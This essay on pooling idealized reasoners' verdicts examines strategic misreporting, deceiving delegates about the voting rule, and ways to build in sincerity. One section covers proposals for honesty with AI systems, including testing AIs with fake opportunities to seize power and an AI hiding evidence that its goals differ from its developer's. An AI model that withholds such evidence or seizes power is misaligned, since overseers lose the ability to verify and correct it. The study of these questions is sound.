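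That person would approve of concealment only if they minded large misses disproportionately. If the harm grows with the square of the distance, the average harm is about 467 with concealment and 567 without it. A designer therefore can't assume that people would approve of concealment just because it makes them sincere, since they may prefer the result they get by exaggerating.

A committee member can agree not to be told the method and still not know it afterwards, but a member who agrees that the chair may lie about the method will discount whatever the chair announces. For the lie to work, the chair would have to make sure the member forgot the agreement, or get somebody else to agree on the member's behalf.

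The living C could agree to let the designer deceive an idealized simulation of C, who would not remember agreeing. C can reasonably accept how the deception affects C's own interests, for example by producing a result further from C's verdict. It is much less clear that C can consent for the simulated C, who may spend years deliberating under a false belief and has never had the chance to refuse.

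### Deceiving reasoners who exist

Kira's delegates don't exist, so she can't wrong them. But a designer who runs the deliberation with detailed simulations of people or AI systems in place of the delegates may be deceiving someone. This depends partly on whether the reasoners are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter morally for their own sake.

The more faithfully a simulation reproduces C's thinking, the better the case for treating its verdict as C's, but the harder it is to deny that it deserves the same honesty as C. A designer could reply that a system might predict C's conclusion without having any experiences, much as a pollster can predict a vote without reproducing anyone's thoughts. That reply is fairly convincing for a quick prediction, but less so for a simulation that works through years of C's reflection in detail.

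For AI systems, the most detailed discussion is Lukas Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs* (Redwood Research, 2025). He writes that AIs may at some point be moral patients, in which case it may be wrong to deceive them in certain ways. His example of an egregious case is begging an AI to trust in our goodness and then immediately betraying it. But he thinks it is acceptable for a company to mislead AIs about safety measures, or to test them with fake opportunities to seize power, if it also tries to treat them well by offering compensation and honest negotiation.

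Finnveden adds that the company should tell some copies of the AI about the deception and let them object or negotiate. He acknowledges that an AI given one prompt may not be happy for a copy with a very different prompt to represent it. The same doubt applies when the living C consents on behalf of the simulated C.

In its 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes the character and values it wants its AI models to have, Anthropic calls Claude's moral status deeply uncertain. It says it cares about being honest with Claude but has to balance honesty against other considerations, including the need to test Claude in artificial scenarios that would be dangerous or infeasible to carry out for real. It hopes at least to "help Claude trust us when it counts", and acknowledges that research on Claude raises questions about what sort of consent Claude can give.

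This is far from a promise never to deceive Claude, but Anthropic does undertake to "tell Claude the things it needs to know about its situation". Applied to pooling, that standard would allow a designer who asks reasoners for a budget share not to mention that their answers will be averaged, because those answers don't depend on the rule. It would count against telling three reasoners that each decides alone when in fact one approval among them is enough, because they need to know the real rule to decide well.

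### The effect on later assurances

Deception can also do harm even if the reasoners are not moral patients. People may later need an AI system to believe them, and the system has few independent ways to check what they say. Finnveden gives the example of a company that offers an AI payment for evidence that its goals differ from the company's. If the AI expects endless made-up situations, it may reasonably suspect that the payment isn't real and keep the evidence to itself.

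Finnveden therefore proposes that companies avoid deceiving AIs about situations in which the companies may want to make honest deals. These situations include tests of what an AI values, in which people give it resources and let it choose how to use them. Asking an AI reasoner for a verdict that will help determine a real decision seems similar. A lie about how the verdict will count would then damage trust in the kind of exchange he most wants to protect.

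His second proposal is an "honesty string", a piece of text that a company would include only when everything it tells the AI in that context is true. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) develops this into a pair of tags that mark statements an AI can trust. Only designated staff could use the tags, and a compliance officer would review their use every quarter. The policy makes exceptions for text used in a model's initial training and for certain models that have learned not to rely on the tags.

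Forethought also explains why deception outside the tags can do damage. If a company makes its strongest possible promises of honesty in an experiment and then breaks them, an AI that knows about this could reasonably wonder whether the official honesty policy is part of another experiment. Ending a simulation as soon as the reasoners have reported doesn't remove this risk, because later systems can learn what happened from records or published accounts. The risk is smaller if the designer will use the procedure only once, but the designer may still need the trust of other AI systems and of the people whose counterparts were deceived.

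The same tags could make concealment harder. A designer who uses the median could use them to say so credibly, and reasoners might take an untagged statement as a sign that the rule is something else. Forethought intends the tags to be rare enough that their absence is not significant evidence of deception, but a reasoner might expect a designer to use them for a decision this important.

The third proposal is compensation. Finnveden suggests that companies promise to compensate AIs for harms they suffer as a result of helping the companies, especially when the AIs were deceived. This would be difficult if the reasoner was harmed by losing influence over the result. For example, sincere averaging harms A by making the budget share 60 instead of 50. Lowering the share to compensate A would undo the result the designer hid the rule to get, so the designer would have to offer A something else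 of value.

A designer can avoid much of this damage by admitting that some of the information may be false. Finnveden would not consider it deceptive to tell AIs that some of what they have learned about a topic is false, without saying which parts. Similarly, for experiments that offer AIs deals, he recommends that the company say it doesn't vouch for everything the AI has heard but promise to keep specific commitments. The designer of a parliament could likewise warn the delegates that the description of the voting they were given might be inaccurate, while promising that every vote would count. The delegates would then be unsure of the rule instead of certain of a false one, and that uncertainty can still be enough for the larger bloc to compromise.

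## How could honesty be built into an idealized reasoner?

A designer who requires sincerity can tell the reasoners everything about the pooling rule, which avoids the objections to deceiving them. But the designer still has to specify what makes the reports sincere, and there are at least four ways to do it. The designer can read the verdict directly, so that nobody reports anything, give the reasoner a motive to tell the truth, or make it impossible to submit anything except the verdict. The designer can also have the reasoner report honestly to a proxy, which then works out the most effective report to submit. In the budget example, honest reasoners with proxies get exactly the same result as they would by exaggerating.

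### Reading the verdict

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) treats a choice under moral uncertainty as an election in which the voters are moral theories, each weighted by the decision-maker's credence in it. Voting theorists often favour Condorcet methods, which elect any candidate who beats every rival head to head, partly because voters can seldom gain by misreporting their preferences under them. MacAskill and colleagues disregard this advantage because "we have no need to worry about theories 'lying'". The decision-maker knows how each theory ranks the options, so no theory can misreport its ranking.

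They can therefore choose a voting rule on other grounds. They reject Condorcet methods because, under them, raising one's credence in a theory can make the result worse by that theory's own standards. For theories that only rank the options, they recommend the Borda method, which is fairly easy to manipulate when the voters are people.

In one of their examples, a manager called Jason has three applicants for a job: a single mother with no other options for work, a well-qualified graduate from a privileged background, and a young man from a poor background who could find other work. His credences are as follows:

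- 30 percent in a virtue theory that ranks them mother, graduate, young man.
- 30 percent in a non-consequentialist theory that ranks them graduate, young man, mother.
- 40 percent in a consequentialist theory that ranks them young man, mother, graduate.

Under Borda, the young man wins with 110 points, against 100 for the mother and 90 for the graduate. Suppose the virtue theory had a delegate who could submit any ranking. The delegate could raise the graduate to 120 points by ranking the graduate above the mother. The graduate would then beat the young man, which is an improvement according to the virtue theory. Jason doesn't face this problem because he fills in the ranking himself from what he knows of the theory.

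To read a verdict, a designer must specify where to find it and how to recognize it. This is easy for a theory whose content is already known, because that content includes its ranking of the options. But a person's verdict doesn't exist until they have deliberated, and then only as a state of their mind.

HCH doesn't solve this problem because its output is the answer Hugh gives, and its definition includes no separate record of what he concluded that a designer could compare with that answer. A designer who simulated Hugh's brain could inspect it, but would need to know which brain states mean that Hugh has concluded a project deserves 40 percent, rather than that he is considering the figure or preparing to say it. The AI that Yudkowsky imagines looking inside Fred's mind would need the same knowledge.

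### A motive for telling the truth

If the designer has to rely on a report, the reasoner could be one that cares about honesty. Dutta and Sen (2012), in *Nash implementation with partially honest individuals*, studied how little of this motive is enough. A partially honest person, in their sense, tells the truth unless lying would get them a better result.

In their model, everyone knows everyone's preferences, but the designer doesn't. The designer has a rule that gives the acceptable result or results for each possible set of preferences, and wants a procedure whose equilibria always produce those results and no others. Without any honesty, this is possible only if the rule satisfies a demanding condition called monotonicity. It requires that if an option is acceptable under one set of preferences but not under another, at least one person who liked it at least as much as some alternative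 under the first set likes it less than that alternative under the second. If people can have any preferences at all, a rule that always picks a single result can meet this condition only by picking the same result every time.

Dutta and Sen prove that monotonicity becomes unnecessary if there are at least three people and at least one of them is partially honest. The designer doesn't need to know which one. The rule only has to satisfy No Veto Power, which means that an option must be acceptable if everyone, or everyone but one person, likes it best. The procedure works like this:

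1. Each person announces what everyone's preferences are, a result and a whole number.
2. If everyone, or everyone but one person, announces the same preferences and the same result, and the rule accepts that result for those preferences, it is the outcome.
3. Otherwise, whoever announced the highest number gets the result they announced.

If everyone tells the same lie, a single person who switches to the truth doesn't change the outcome, because all the others still agree. A partially honest person therefore switches, so the shared lie isn't an equilibrium. If everyone tells the truth, nobody can change the outcome alone, so nobody has a reason to switch. If people disagree, all but at most one of them could choose the outcome by announcing a higher number. They will leave the outcome alone only if it is already their favorite, and No Veto Power makes such an outcome acceptable.

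Economists have criticized the contest over numbers because whoever is losing can always name a higher one. The rest of the theorem is fairly robust. Dutta and Sen show that a similar result holds even if there is only a small chance that one particular person is partially honest. But with two people, many rules still cannot be implemented even if both are partially honest.

A preference for honesty that only breaks ties is enough here because the procedure creates ties. The median also creates ties in the budget example. If A, B and C all reported 70, none of them could change the result alone, so this would be an equilibrium among people who don't care about honesty. If A were partially honest, A would report 40 instead. B could then bring the median down to 50 by reporting honestly too. *Single-peaked domains with designer uncertainty* (2021) uses one agent's preference for honesty in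 a similar way, for a designer who wants to use a median but doesn't know the order of the options along the line.

The mean creates no such ties, since any change in a report moves the result. If the others report 50 and 100, the mean is 50 when A reports 0 and 63.3 when A reports 40, so a partially honest A still reports 0. The theorem doesn't cover the mean either, because the mean violates No Veto Power. If the verdicts were 40, 40 and 90, two of the three reasoners would like 40 best, but the mean would be 56.7.

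Dutta and Sen also prove a theorem that doesn't need that condition. If all the participants are partially honest, a very simple procedure works for any rule that picks a single result, provided the designer can penalize some people without affecting others. The designer can do this when dividing goods, by giving one person nothing while the rest keep their shares, but not when setting a budget share that applies to everybody.

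Both theorems also depend on what people are honest about. Each participant describes everyone's preferences. In *Treading a fine line*, Lombardi and Yoshihara (2017) examine weaker standards of honesty, under which participants need to be truthful only about some members of the group, always including themselves. If the only partially honest person minds lying only about themself, they have no reason to abandon a shared lie about somebody else. So a designer who relies on a motive to be honest must specify what the reasoner has to be truthful about, as well as how much truth matters compared with the result.

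### How strong must the motive be?

A strong enough preference for truth would remove the problem. Dutta and Sen remark in a footnote that it might make the theory of designing such procedures trivial. In the budget example, suppose each reasoner considers any misreport as bad as having the result a fixed number of points further from their verdict. When the others are honest, misreporting can bring the result 13.3 points closer to A's verdict, 10 closer to B's or 3.3 closer to C's. If the fixed number is more than 13.3 for each of them, honest reporting is an equilibrium and the result is 60.

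A weaker motive for honesty can be worse than none. If lying carries a penalty of 5 points, A still reports 0, but B and C don't find it worthwhile to misreport, so they report 50 and 90. The result is 46.7, which is further from the sincere mean of 60 than the 50 they would reach if none of them minded lying. This happens because C no longer exaggerates upward, which would have partly offset A's low report.

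The motive for honesty can be weaker in larger groups, because no reasoner can move the mean of n reports by more than 100/n points. With 1,000 reasoners, the motive only has to outweigh a shift of a tenth of a point. But when the budget belongs to a whole civilization, a tenth of a point may matter a great deal to someone who cares about the project.

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) provides some evidence of how strong this motive is in real people. It combines 90 experimental studies in which 44,390 people in 47 countries privately observed a random outcome, such as the roll of a die, and were paid according to the outcome they reported. Nobody could tell whether any individual had lied, but the researchers could compare a group's reports with what chance would produce.

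Average earnings were 0.234 on a scale where 0 is what an honest group would earn and 1 is what a group would earn by always claiming the maximum. So people gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. Higher stakes made very little difference, although the potential gain ranged from a few cents to $50. Many lies also fell short of the maximum. In almost every experiment with six possible outcomes, people reported the second-highest more often than chance would predict.

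Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. In one, raising the chance of a high-paying draw from 10 to 60 percent increased the share of people who lied upwards by almost 30 percentage points. In another, people exaggerated less when the experimenters could see what they had drawn. Of the many explanations they considered, only two fitted all the results, and both combined a wish to be honest with a wish to be seen as honest.

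An idealized reasoner who kept an ordinary person's attitude to lying would therefore probably avoid the largest misreports, but not all misreports. The wish to be seen as honest would have less effect on a reasoner whose verdict nobody else could discover. A designer could strengthen this wish by letting the reasoners learn one another's verdicts, but that would also help them work out which misreports would benefit them.

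These experiments deliberately excluded strategic interaction, and most of the lies won the participant a little money from the experimenter. Someone who believes that a false number would save lives is in a very different position, so we can't infer much about that person from the small effects of stakes up to $50. A designer who wants dependable honesty would have to set the strength of the motive directly instead of relying on whatever motive the actual person has.

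### Making a misreport impossible

The designer can instead let the reasoner want anything but restrict what they can submit. Dutta and Sen describe work by Corchón and Herrero (2004), who assume that the true situation limits which announcements a person can make. Corchón and Herrero call the permitted announcements decent, and for one version of decency they also do not need monotonicity.

To apply this to A, the designer must specify which reports are permissible for each verdict. If A's verdict is 40, the only permissible report might be 40. The designer must also say what happens when A tries to submit 0. The attempt might fail, the system might replace the number with 40, or A might be unable to form the intention.

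The designer of a thought experiment can stipulate the restriction, as Newberry and Ord stipulate their delegates' ignorance, but in a running simulation something has to enforce it. Exact enforcement would take a device that blocks every number except A's verdict. Such a device must already have read the verdict from A's mind, so the designer could take the verdict from the device and skip the report.

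Rough enforcement is more useful. Suppose a system can't identify a verdict exactly but can reject any report more than 10 points away from it. In equilibrium, A reports 30, B reports 40 and C reports 100, giving a result of 56.7, which is much closer to the sincere mean of 60 than the 50 they reach without any check. More generally, if every report is within d points of the verdict, the mean of the reports is within d points of the sincere mean, regardless of how clever the reasoners are or how many take part. The designer needs to enforce this limit reliably but doesn't need to know anyone's motives.

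A check like this is harder to define when the verdict isn't a number. If the verdict is about what code an AI should run, the designer has to decide which other answers are close to it, and a small change in the code may have large effects.

### An honest reasoner with a strategic proxy

Suppose A, B and C are completely honest, but each has a proxy who knows the pooling rule is the mean. Each reasoner tells their proxy their verdict. The proxies share this information, make the same deductions strategic reasoners would, and submit the numbers that are best for the people they represent. They submit 0, 50 and 100, and the result is 50. The pooling rule still receives exaggerated reports, even though A, B and C all told the truth.

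This is an instance of a general result that economists call the revelation principle. In the standard version, each person chooses a report based on their private information, and nobody can gain by choosing differently. Suppose each person now has a proxy that asks for this information and submits the report the person would have chosen if they had it. Lying to the proxy would only make it submit a report that the person could have chosen anyway, and none of those reports was better. So people have no reason to lie, and the results are the same as before. Anything a rule achieves when people behave strategically can therefore also be achieved by another rule that they answer honestly.

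The proxies in the budget example use all three verdicts, so the standard argument doesn't quite apply to them, but we can show in another way that nobody gains by lying to them. In equilibrium under the mean, everyone whose verdict is above the result has a report of 100, and everyone whose verdict is below it has a report of 0. The result must therefore be either someone's verdict or a multiple of 33.3. It is the median of the three verdicts and two fixed numbers, 33.3 and 66.7. For A, B and C, the five numbers in order are 33.3, 40, 50, 66.7 and 90, so the result is 50.

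The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) describes the fixed numbers as the reports of "phantom voters". Like an ordinary median, a median with phantoms is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked, but it behaves a little more like the mean. If the verdicts were 10, 20 and 90, the ordinary median would be 20, but the proxies would reach 33.3.

In *Approval-rating systems that never reward insincerity*, LeGrand and Cytron look at the same problem in online ratings. People who rate sellers on a site such as eBay can see the results so far, and may exaggerate their ratings to move the average. LeGrand and Cytron explore several rating systems that give raters no reason to exaggerate.

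Such systems are useful to a designer who wants honest answers and accepts the strategic result, but not to one who wants C's 90 to count as 90. After receiving the verdicts 40, 50 and 90, the second designer might be tempted to discard the proxies and take the mean. But if the reasoners expected this, they would have the original incentive to misreport, and only a motive or a restriction could keep them honest.

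A sincerity requirement must therefore cover everything that happens between the verdict and the pooling rule. In HCH, for example, Hugh could honestly tell the machine that his verdict is 40 and ask what number he should submit. The copy who gets the question might work out that the best number is 0. Reporting 0 would misstate the verdict, even though no one inside HCH has lied to anyone.

### Trained voters in a trolley problem

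Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, compared strategic proxies with direct reading in small experiments set in gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments made of squares. A trolley is heading toward X people, and an agent can do nothing or divert it onto a track with fewer people. In some versions, the agent can also push a large man in front of the trolley. The utilitarian theory counts all harm equally, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent actively causes.

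In Nash voting, the researchers train a separate voter for each theory. The voter has a budget of votes to cast for or against the available actions, and it learns to get the best results according to its theory. It is a proxy that turns the theory's true values into tactical votes. At each step, the agent takes the action with the highest total vote, weighted by credence.

In variance voting, the system learns how good each action is according to each theory and calculates the votes directly. If Qᵢ(a) is the value of action a according to theory i, the vote is

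(Qᵢ(a) − μᵢ) / σᵢ,

where μᵢ is the average value of the available actions and σᵢ measures how widely the theory's values typically vary. This puts theories with different scales on an equal footing. Some adjustment of this kind is necessary even if a designer can read values perfectly, because multiplying all of a theory's values by ten doesn't change what the theory recommends.

The two methods responded differently to the stakes. With two possible actions and a single decision, Nash voting always followed the theory with the higher credence, regardless of X, because each voter had a reason to spend its entire budget even if the decision mattered little to its theory. Under variance voting, the agent diverted the trolley more readily as X increased.

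Variance voting was also better at finding compromises. In the version with three actions, pushing the man is best according to the utilitarian theory and worst according to the deontological one, which favors doing nothing. Diverting the trolley toward two people is a compromise. Nash voting never selected this compromise, apart from minor artifacts, while variance voting selected it whenever the credences were fairly similar. The table works through the case where X is 10 and the credences are equal. It standardizes the values within this one situation for simplicity, whereas Ecoffet and Lehman average the variation over many situations.

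| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Combined vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Divert toward two people | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

Nash voting did better than variance voting when the researchers added a "doomsday" action that neither theory would choose, with a value of −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the deontological one. Ideally, adding such an option shouldn't affect the choice between the others, and under Nash voting it didn't. Under variance voting, it often changed the outcome from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The doomsday action greatly increases the variation in the utilitarian values, so when variance voting adjusts for that variation, the difference between harming one person and harming X people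 shrinks to almost nothing. Reading the values honestly doesn't prevent this, because the problem comes from how the method combines them.

### Separating honesty from the voting rule

Ecoffet and Lehman blame tactical voting for Nash voting's failures to respond to stakes and to compromise. That is plausible, but Nash voting differs from variance voting in more than honesty. Nash voting gives voters a budget they can save for later decisions, and variance voting standardizes values in a fixed way. Training under Nash voting was also less stable.

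Two of the researchers' tests show that strategic voting doesn't always produce these failures. In one, the agent faced two trolley problems in a row without knowing the second value of X in advance. Voters sometimes saved their budgets if the first problem was minor, which made Nash voting partly sensitive to the stakes. In the other, each voter trained without knowing which of three theories its opponent represented, and it occasionally accepted the compromise. Uncertainty about an opponent's values therefore reduced the harm from tactical voting, although it didn't make the voters honest.

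In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) designed a method for planning sequences of actions using several moral theories to evaluate them, and applied it to the question of whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2026) argue that a theory's weight should depend on the situation. For example, a firefighting robot with little time to predict consequences should give less weight to a utilitarian assessment that depends on those predictions.

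Szabo and Modgil allow the weights to differ between actions, which can reverse a ranking that every theory shares. Suppose the utilitarian theory gives two actions values of 10 and 8, the deontological theory gives them 2 and 1, and the credences are equal. If unreliable predictions reduce the utilitarian weight to a tenth for the first action only, that action scores about 2.7 and the second scores 4.5, although both theories rank the first higher. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a version of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. They take each theory's values as given, so they don't test what happens when voters misreport.

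A cleaner test of honesty would keep the same voting rule and change only whether the votes are sincere. In the three-action example, if the utilitarian credence is raised to 55 percent and nothing else changes, diverting the trolley still wins when both sides vote sincerely. But a utilitarian delegate who can submit false values could claim 4 for pushing the man, 1 for diverting the trolley and 0 for doing nothing. These are the deontological values with the signs reversed, so after standardization the two sets of votes are exact opposites. The side with 55 percent of the weight then prevails, and the agent pushes the man.

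## Does required sincerity change whose judgment is captured?

Any method of building in honesty gives the designer reports that match the verdicts. But suppose the actual A, after years of calm reflection, would have reported 0 without regret. The honest A in the specification does something the actual A would reject, so it isn't obvious that the designer is still consulting A. How much this matters depends on why we idealize people, and philosophers disagree about that.

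### What may a designer add?

Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) analyses moral statements in terms of how an ideal observer would react. Roughly, an act is wrong if any such observer would disapprove of it. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how things seem to everyone, has no personal stake in the matter and no feelings for particular people, and is consistent. In other respects the observer is a normal person. Firth used "ideal" much as a physicist uses "perfect" in "perfect vacuum", not to mean virtuous. He wanted to explain what moral terms mean without using them in the explanation, so his list of traits leaves out honesty. The observer doesn't need to be honest anyway, because it only reacts and never submits a report.

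The list still removes more than ignorance and error. Parents can care more about their own children than about strangers without being wrong about any fact, but Firth's observer has no such attachments.

Peter Railton's "Facts and Values" (1986) proposes that a person's good is what they would want their actual self to want or pursue if they were fully and vividly informed about themselves and their circumstances, and made no mistakes in reasoning about facts or means. Philosophers often picture this informed self as an advisor. Railton's changes to the person remove only ignorance and error, and someone who knows everything relevant and reasons perfectly can still see nothing wrong with a false report.

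Railton also had a reason not to change people further, since he wanted an account of a person's good that would not be intolerably alienating to that person. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, raises this worry by asking why people should take an interest in their own good if it need not be connected to their motivations. The actual A could ask the same about a report that only an artificially honest A would submit.

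Some accounts do allow a designer to add virtues. Kawall (2002), in *Virtue Theory and Ideal Observers*, proposes that an action is right if an unimpaired, fully informed and virtuous observer would deem it right. He makes the observer fully informed because virtuous people can perform poorly when they lack knowledge or face adverse circumstances. A designer who accepted this account could add honesty, though they would still have to decide what honesty demands when lives depend on a number. But the result would be a virtuous person's judgment, and it would be A's only if A were already virtuous, so anyone who defends required sincerity this way can no longer claim to be consulting A.

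### Does full information already change people?

In the 1990s, two philosophers argued that even full information changes a person more than it seems to. Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) called the approach unworkable. In one of his examples, to compare all the first kisses a person might have, the advisor would need to know what each would be like as a first kiss, which nobody who has already experienced several can know. Sobel adds that the limitations the theory removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" (quoted in Murphy 1999).

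Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, argued that the advisor may not care about the same things as the person they advise. Norlin's (1995) review describes someone who freely points out friends' faults. The advisor must empathize with the friends to understand the discomfort this causes. But if the person has no empathy, the advisor's wishes may not move them any more than the wishes of an imaginary self who loves chocolate would move someone who hates it.

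Rosati also doubted that an advisor who could fully appreciate two very different lives, one of sympathy and one of obtuseness, would have enough character left to prefer either. Norlin replies that she does not show that such an advisor is impossible. He also suggests that she might accept an account that gives people only as much information as they can take in.

These objections weaken the contrast between removing ignorance and adding a virtue. If knowing how friends feel requires empathy, a designer can't fully inform some people without also making them kinder. So a change of character is not, by itself, an objection specific to required sincerity. But anyone who agrees with Rosati that such changes undermine the advisor's authority will also object to adding honesty.

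Another of Rosati's arguments is more helpful. Beaulieu explains in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that, as Rosati points out, people may hold personal ideals that conflict with their current motives. Suppose A habitually exaggerates but wishes to be someone who doesn't. Making the idealized A honest then brings that reasoner closer to what A values, as Yudkowsky's extrapolation might. But someone who is content to mislead others in a good cause has no such ideal. Required sincerity applies to everyone, but this argument permits it only for people who hold the ideal.

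### Enoch's watch

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) challenges idealization more generally. Sobel (2009) recounts in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that Enoch compares idealizing a person to looking after a watch. We have reason to keep the battery charged because there is a correct time for the watch to show. If whatever the watch showed were correct by definition, we would have no such reason.

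In the same way, it makes sense to improve people's desires if those desires help us discover independent facts about what is good. But in the theories Enoch criticizes, the desires themselves make things good. He concludes that these theories have no principled reason to replace actual desires with idealized ones. They idealize desires to get more plausible results, which he considers ad hoc. He is more lenient toward theories that openly aim to revise our ordinary thinking about value.

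Sobel answers that the reason is obvious. Someone who wants to marry their high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants the marriage as they falsely imagine it. Information lets people respond to the option as it really is. Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The tester may cleanse the person's palate and vary the order of the flavours without any view about which flavour should win. Enoch continued the dispute in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

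Sobel's reason for idealizing does not support adding honesty. A already knows what the project would do with 46.7 percent of the budget, and becoming honest would not make that knowledge more accurate.

But required sincerity does well on Enoch's own test. A's verdict exists before A reports it, just as there is a correct time before anyone looks at the watch. Requiring sincerity so that the report matches the verdict is therefore like charging the watch's battery so that it shows the correct time. The ice cream tester must be sincere too, because a clean palate is no use if the taster then names a different flavour. In this respect, sincerity is easier to justify than full information, as long as it affects only the report.

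### The distortion argument

The case against required sincerity denies that it affects only the report. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An idealized reasoner's judgment has authority because it is what the actual person would conclude, by their own values, without ignorance or error.
2. Some people, after full reflection, would judge it right to misreport when the result matters more than honesty.
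3. Their willingness to misreport therefore comes from their values, and not from ignorance or error.
4. Required sincerity removes that willingness.
5. So the specification replaces these people with someone else, whose judgment lacks the authority the designer was looking for.

Firth and Kawall would reject the first premise, because neither tries to capture a particular person's judgment. The premise better fits Railton's account and any proposal meant to find out what a group's actual members would want.

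A follower of Kant might reject the second premise by arguing that full reflection would show that every lie is wrong. If so, fully idealized reasoners would be honest without being required to be, and the designer could drop the requirement. A designer who thinks the requirement is necessary must suspect that the second premise is true of someone. Sidgwick's defence of secrecy suggests that careful thinkers can approve of some deception.

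The phrase "someone else" in the conclusion can be read in two ways. *What makes me the person I am* distinguishes numerical identity, which is about whether this is the same person as before, from qualitative identity, which consists of the properties a person would have to mention in a full answer to "Who am I?" A remains numerically the same person after becoming more honest, but the distortion argument needs only a change in qualitative identity. The argument's strength therefore varies from person to person. For most people, a willingness to slightly misstate a budget figure would hardly be part of the answer, but for someone who has organized their whole life around doing the most good, refusing to enter a false number that would save lives would be a profound change.

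The fourth premise is the weakest because it is true of only some ways of requiring sincerity. It holds when the designer gives A a new motive, since that changes what A is willing to do. But if the designer reads A's verdict directly, or rejects any number too far from it, A is still willing to do the same things, and that willingness just can't affect the result.

### When sincerity leaves the verdict alone

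The strongest reply to the distortion argument is that requiring sincerity constrains a reasoner's report without changing the reasoner's verdict. This seems right in the budget example. A thinks the project deserves 40 percent whether or not A is willing to lie about it. A strategic A submits 0 only because of how it moves the average, so the 0 doesn't reflect A's view of the project. A designer who wants to know that view needs the honest report.

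The reply works for any question about what is good, how options compare or how likely something is, even a question about honesty. Suppose the designer asks whether it is ever right to lie for a good cause, and A thinks it is. If A must report sincerely, A will answer yes, and the designer will count that answer. A's approval of lying then influences the result openly as an opinion about lying, rather than secretly by leading A to misreport an opinion about a budget.

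The sincerity requirement is harder to apply when the verdict is about what to submit. Suppose the designer asks "What number should you enter?" instead of "What share should the project receive?" A knows that the rule is the mean and concludes that the number to enter is 0. Reporting 0 is sincere because it is A's verdict on the question, so the requirement has achieved nothing. If the designer insists on 40, A has to give what A considers the wrong answer.

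Better wording solves part of this problem, but it returns under some definitions of a good decision. Christiano's U′ rates an action by how good a person would judge it to be after idealized reflection. Reporting 0 is an action, and A would honestly rate it above reporting 40. A designer who accepts A's ratings of all other actions has to explain why this rating doesn't count. A reasonable explanation is that the designer is consulting A about the project, not about how to run the consultation. But this limits A's authority, and A might see no principled reason for the limit.

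In Railton's account, the advisor's answer is already a choice, because it is about what the advisor wants the actual person to want. Suppose someone always saves half of what they resolve to save. An advisor who thinks they should save 10 percent of their income would want them to aim for 20. By Railton's definition, 20 is the right answer, although the advisor believes saving 10 percent would be best. A designer who pooled several such advisors' answers would need to specify which number a sincere advisor reports.

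### When honesty spreads

The reply also has trouble when making someone honest changes their other beliefs and motives. Suppose the designer gives A a horror of deception strong enough to outweigh any gain from misreporting. That horror may well affect A's other judgments. If the budget project trains undercover investigators, the original A might think it deserves 40 percent, while the newly honest A, who finds undercover work repugnant, thinks it deserves 10. Everyone then reports sincerely, but the result is 50 instead of 60. In this case the designer has changed the verdict as well as the report, so the distortion argument succeeds.

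A narrower motive would do less damage. Many people bluff at poker but would never lie under oath, so a designer could try to make A truthful toward the pooling procedure and leave A's other attitudes alone. But idealized reasoners have years to make their views consistent. A may begin to wonder why reporting a false number is worse than using a false identity, and may then either condemn undercover work or give up the scruple about numbers. The designer could protect the scruple from reflection, but it would be odd to give an idealized reasoner a conviction it can't examine.

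A designer could at least check for this distortion by holding a real random dictatorship on a few trial questions, since even a reasoner with no scruples does best to report their verdict under that rule. The designer would put the same questions to A with and without the added motive. If both versions give the same answers, the motive has probably not affected A's thinking on those subjects. On the undercover project, the two versions would report 10 and 40, and the designer would know that something had gone wrong. The test works only if A believes that the lottery is real.

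### Is the requirement unfair to A?

Suppose B and C would report honestly in any case, and only A is willing to lie. Without the requirement, A reports 0, which changes how far each reasoner ends up from the result:

| | Result | A's distance | B's distance | C's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A misreports | 46.7 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 43.3 |
| Sincerity required | 60 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

A can complain that the requirement restricts only A. B and C would have been honest anyway, while A loses 13.3 points because of an unusual view about when lying is right. B also ends up worse off, since A's lie happened to bring the result closer to B's verdict.

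Rules often restrict only the people who would otherwise break them, and this doesn't make the rules unfair. A law against voting twice, for example, makes no difference to anyone content to vote once. So the complaint depends on whether A was entitled to the 13.3 points.

One way to judge this is to ask how much weight A's verdict would need in an honest average to produce 46.7. If B and C count equally, the answer is seven-ninths, which leaves one-ninth for each of them:

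(7 × 40 + 50 + 90) / 9 ≈ 46.7.

By lying, A therefore gets the influence of someone whose opinion counts seven times as much as B's or C's. Nothing about A's evidence or reasoning justifies that. The designer chose the mean to give each verdict a third of the weight.

How much a person gains by lying also depends partly on where the designer happened to end the scale, which has nothing to do with what anyone deserves. If C alone were willing to lie, C could raise the result by no more than 3.3 points, because the scale stops at 100. On a scale that ran to 200, C could report 180 and get a result of exactly 90.

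A has a better argument if everyone would otherwise misreport, because the three reasoners are then closer to the result, on average, than when all are sincere. But honest reports pooled by the median would give the same result. This is a reason for A to argue openly for the median, but it doesn't entitle A to lie while the others tell the truth.

The fairness comparison also weakens the distortion argument. Permitting misreports respects A's view that lying is justified here, but it cuts the weight of B's and C's verdicts from a third each to a ninth each. B and C also care about the result, and have decided after full reflection that this doesn't justify lying. A procedure that lets A lie will favour the values of whoever has the fewest scruples, so dropping the sincerity requirement still distorts someone's contribution.

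### A defence of strategic voting

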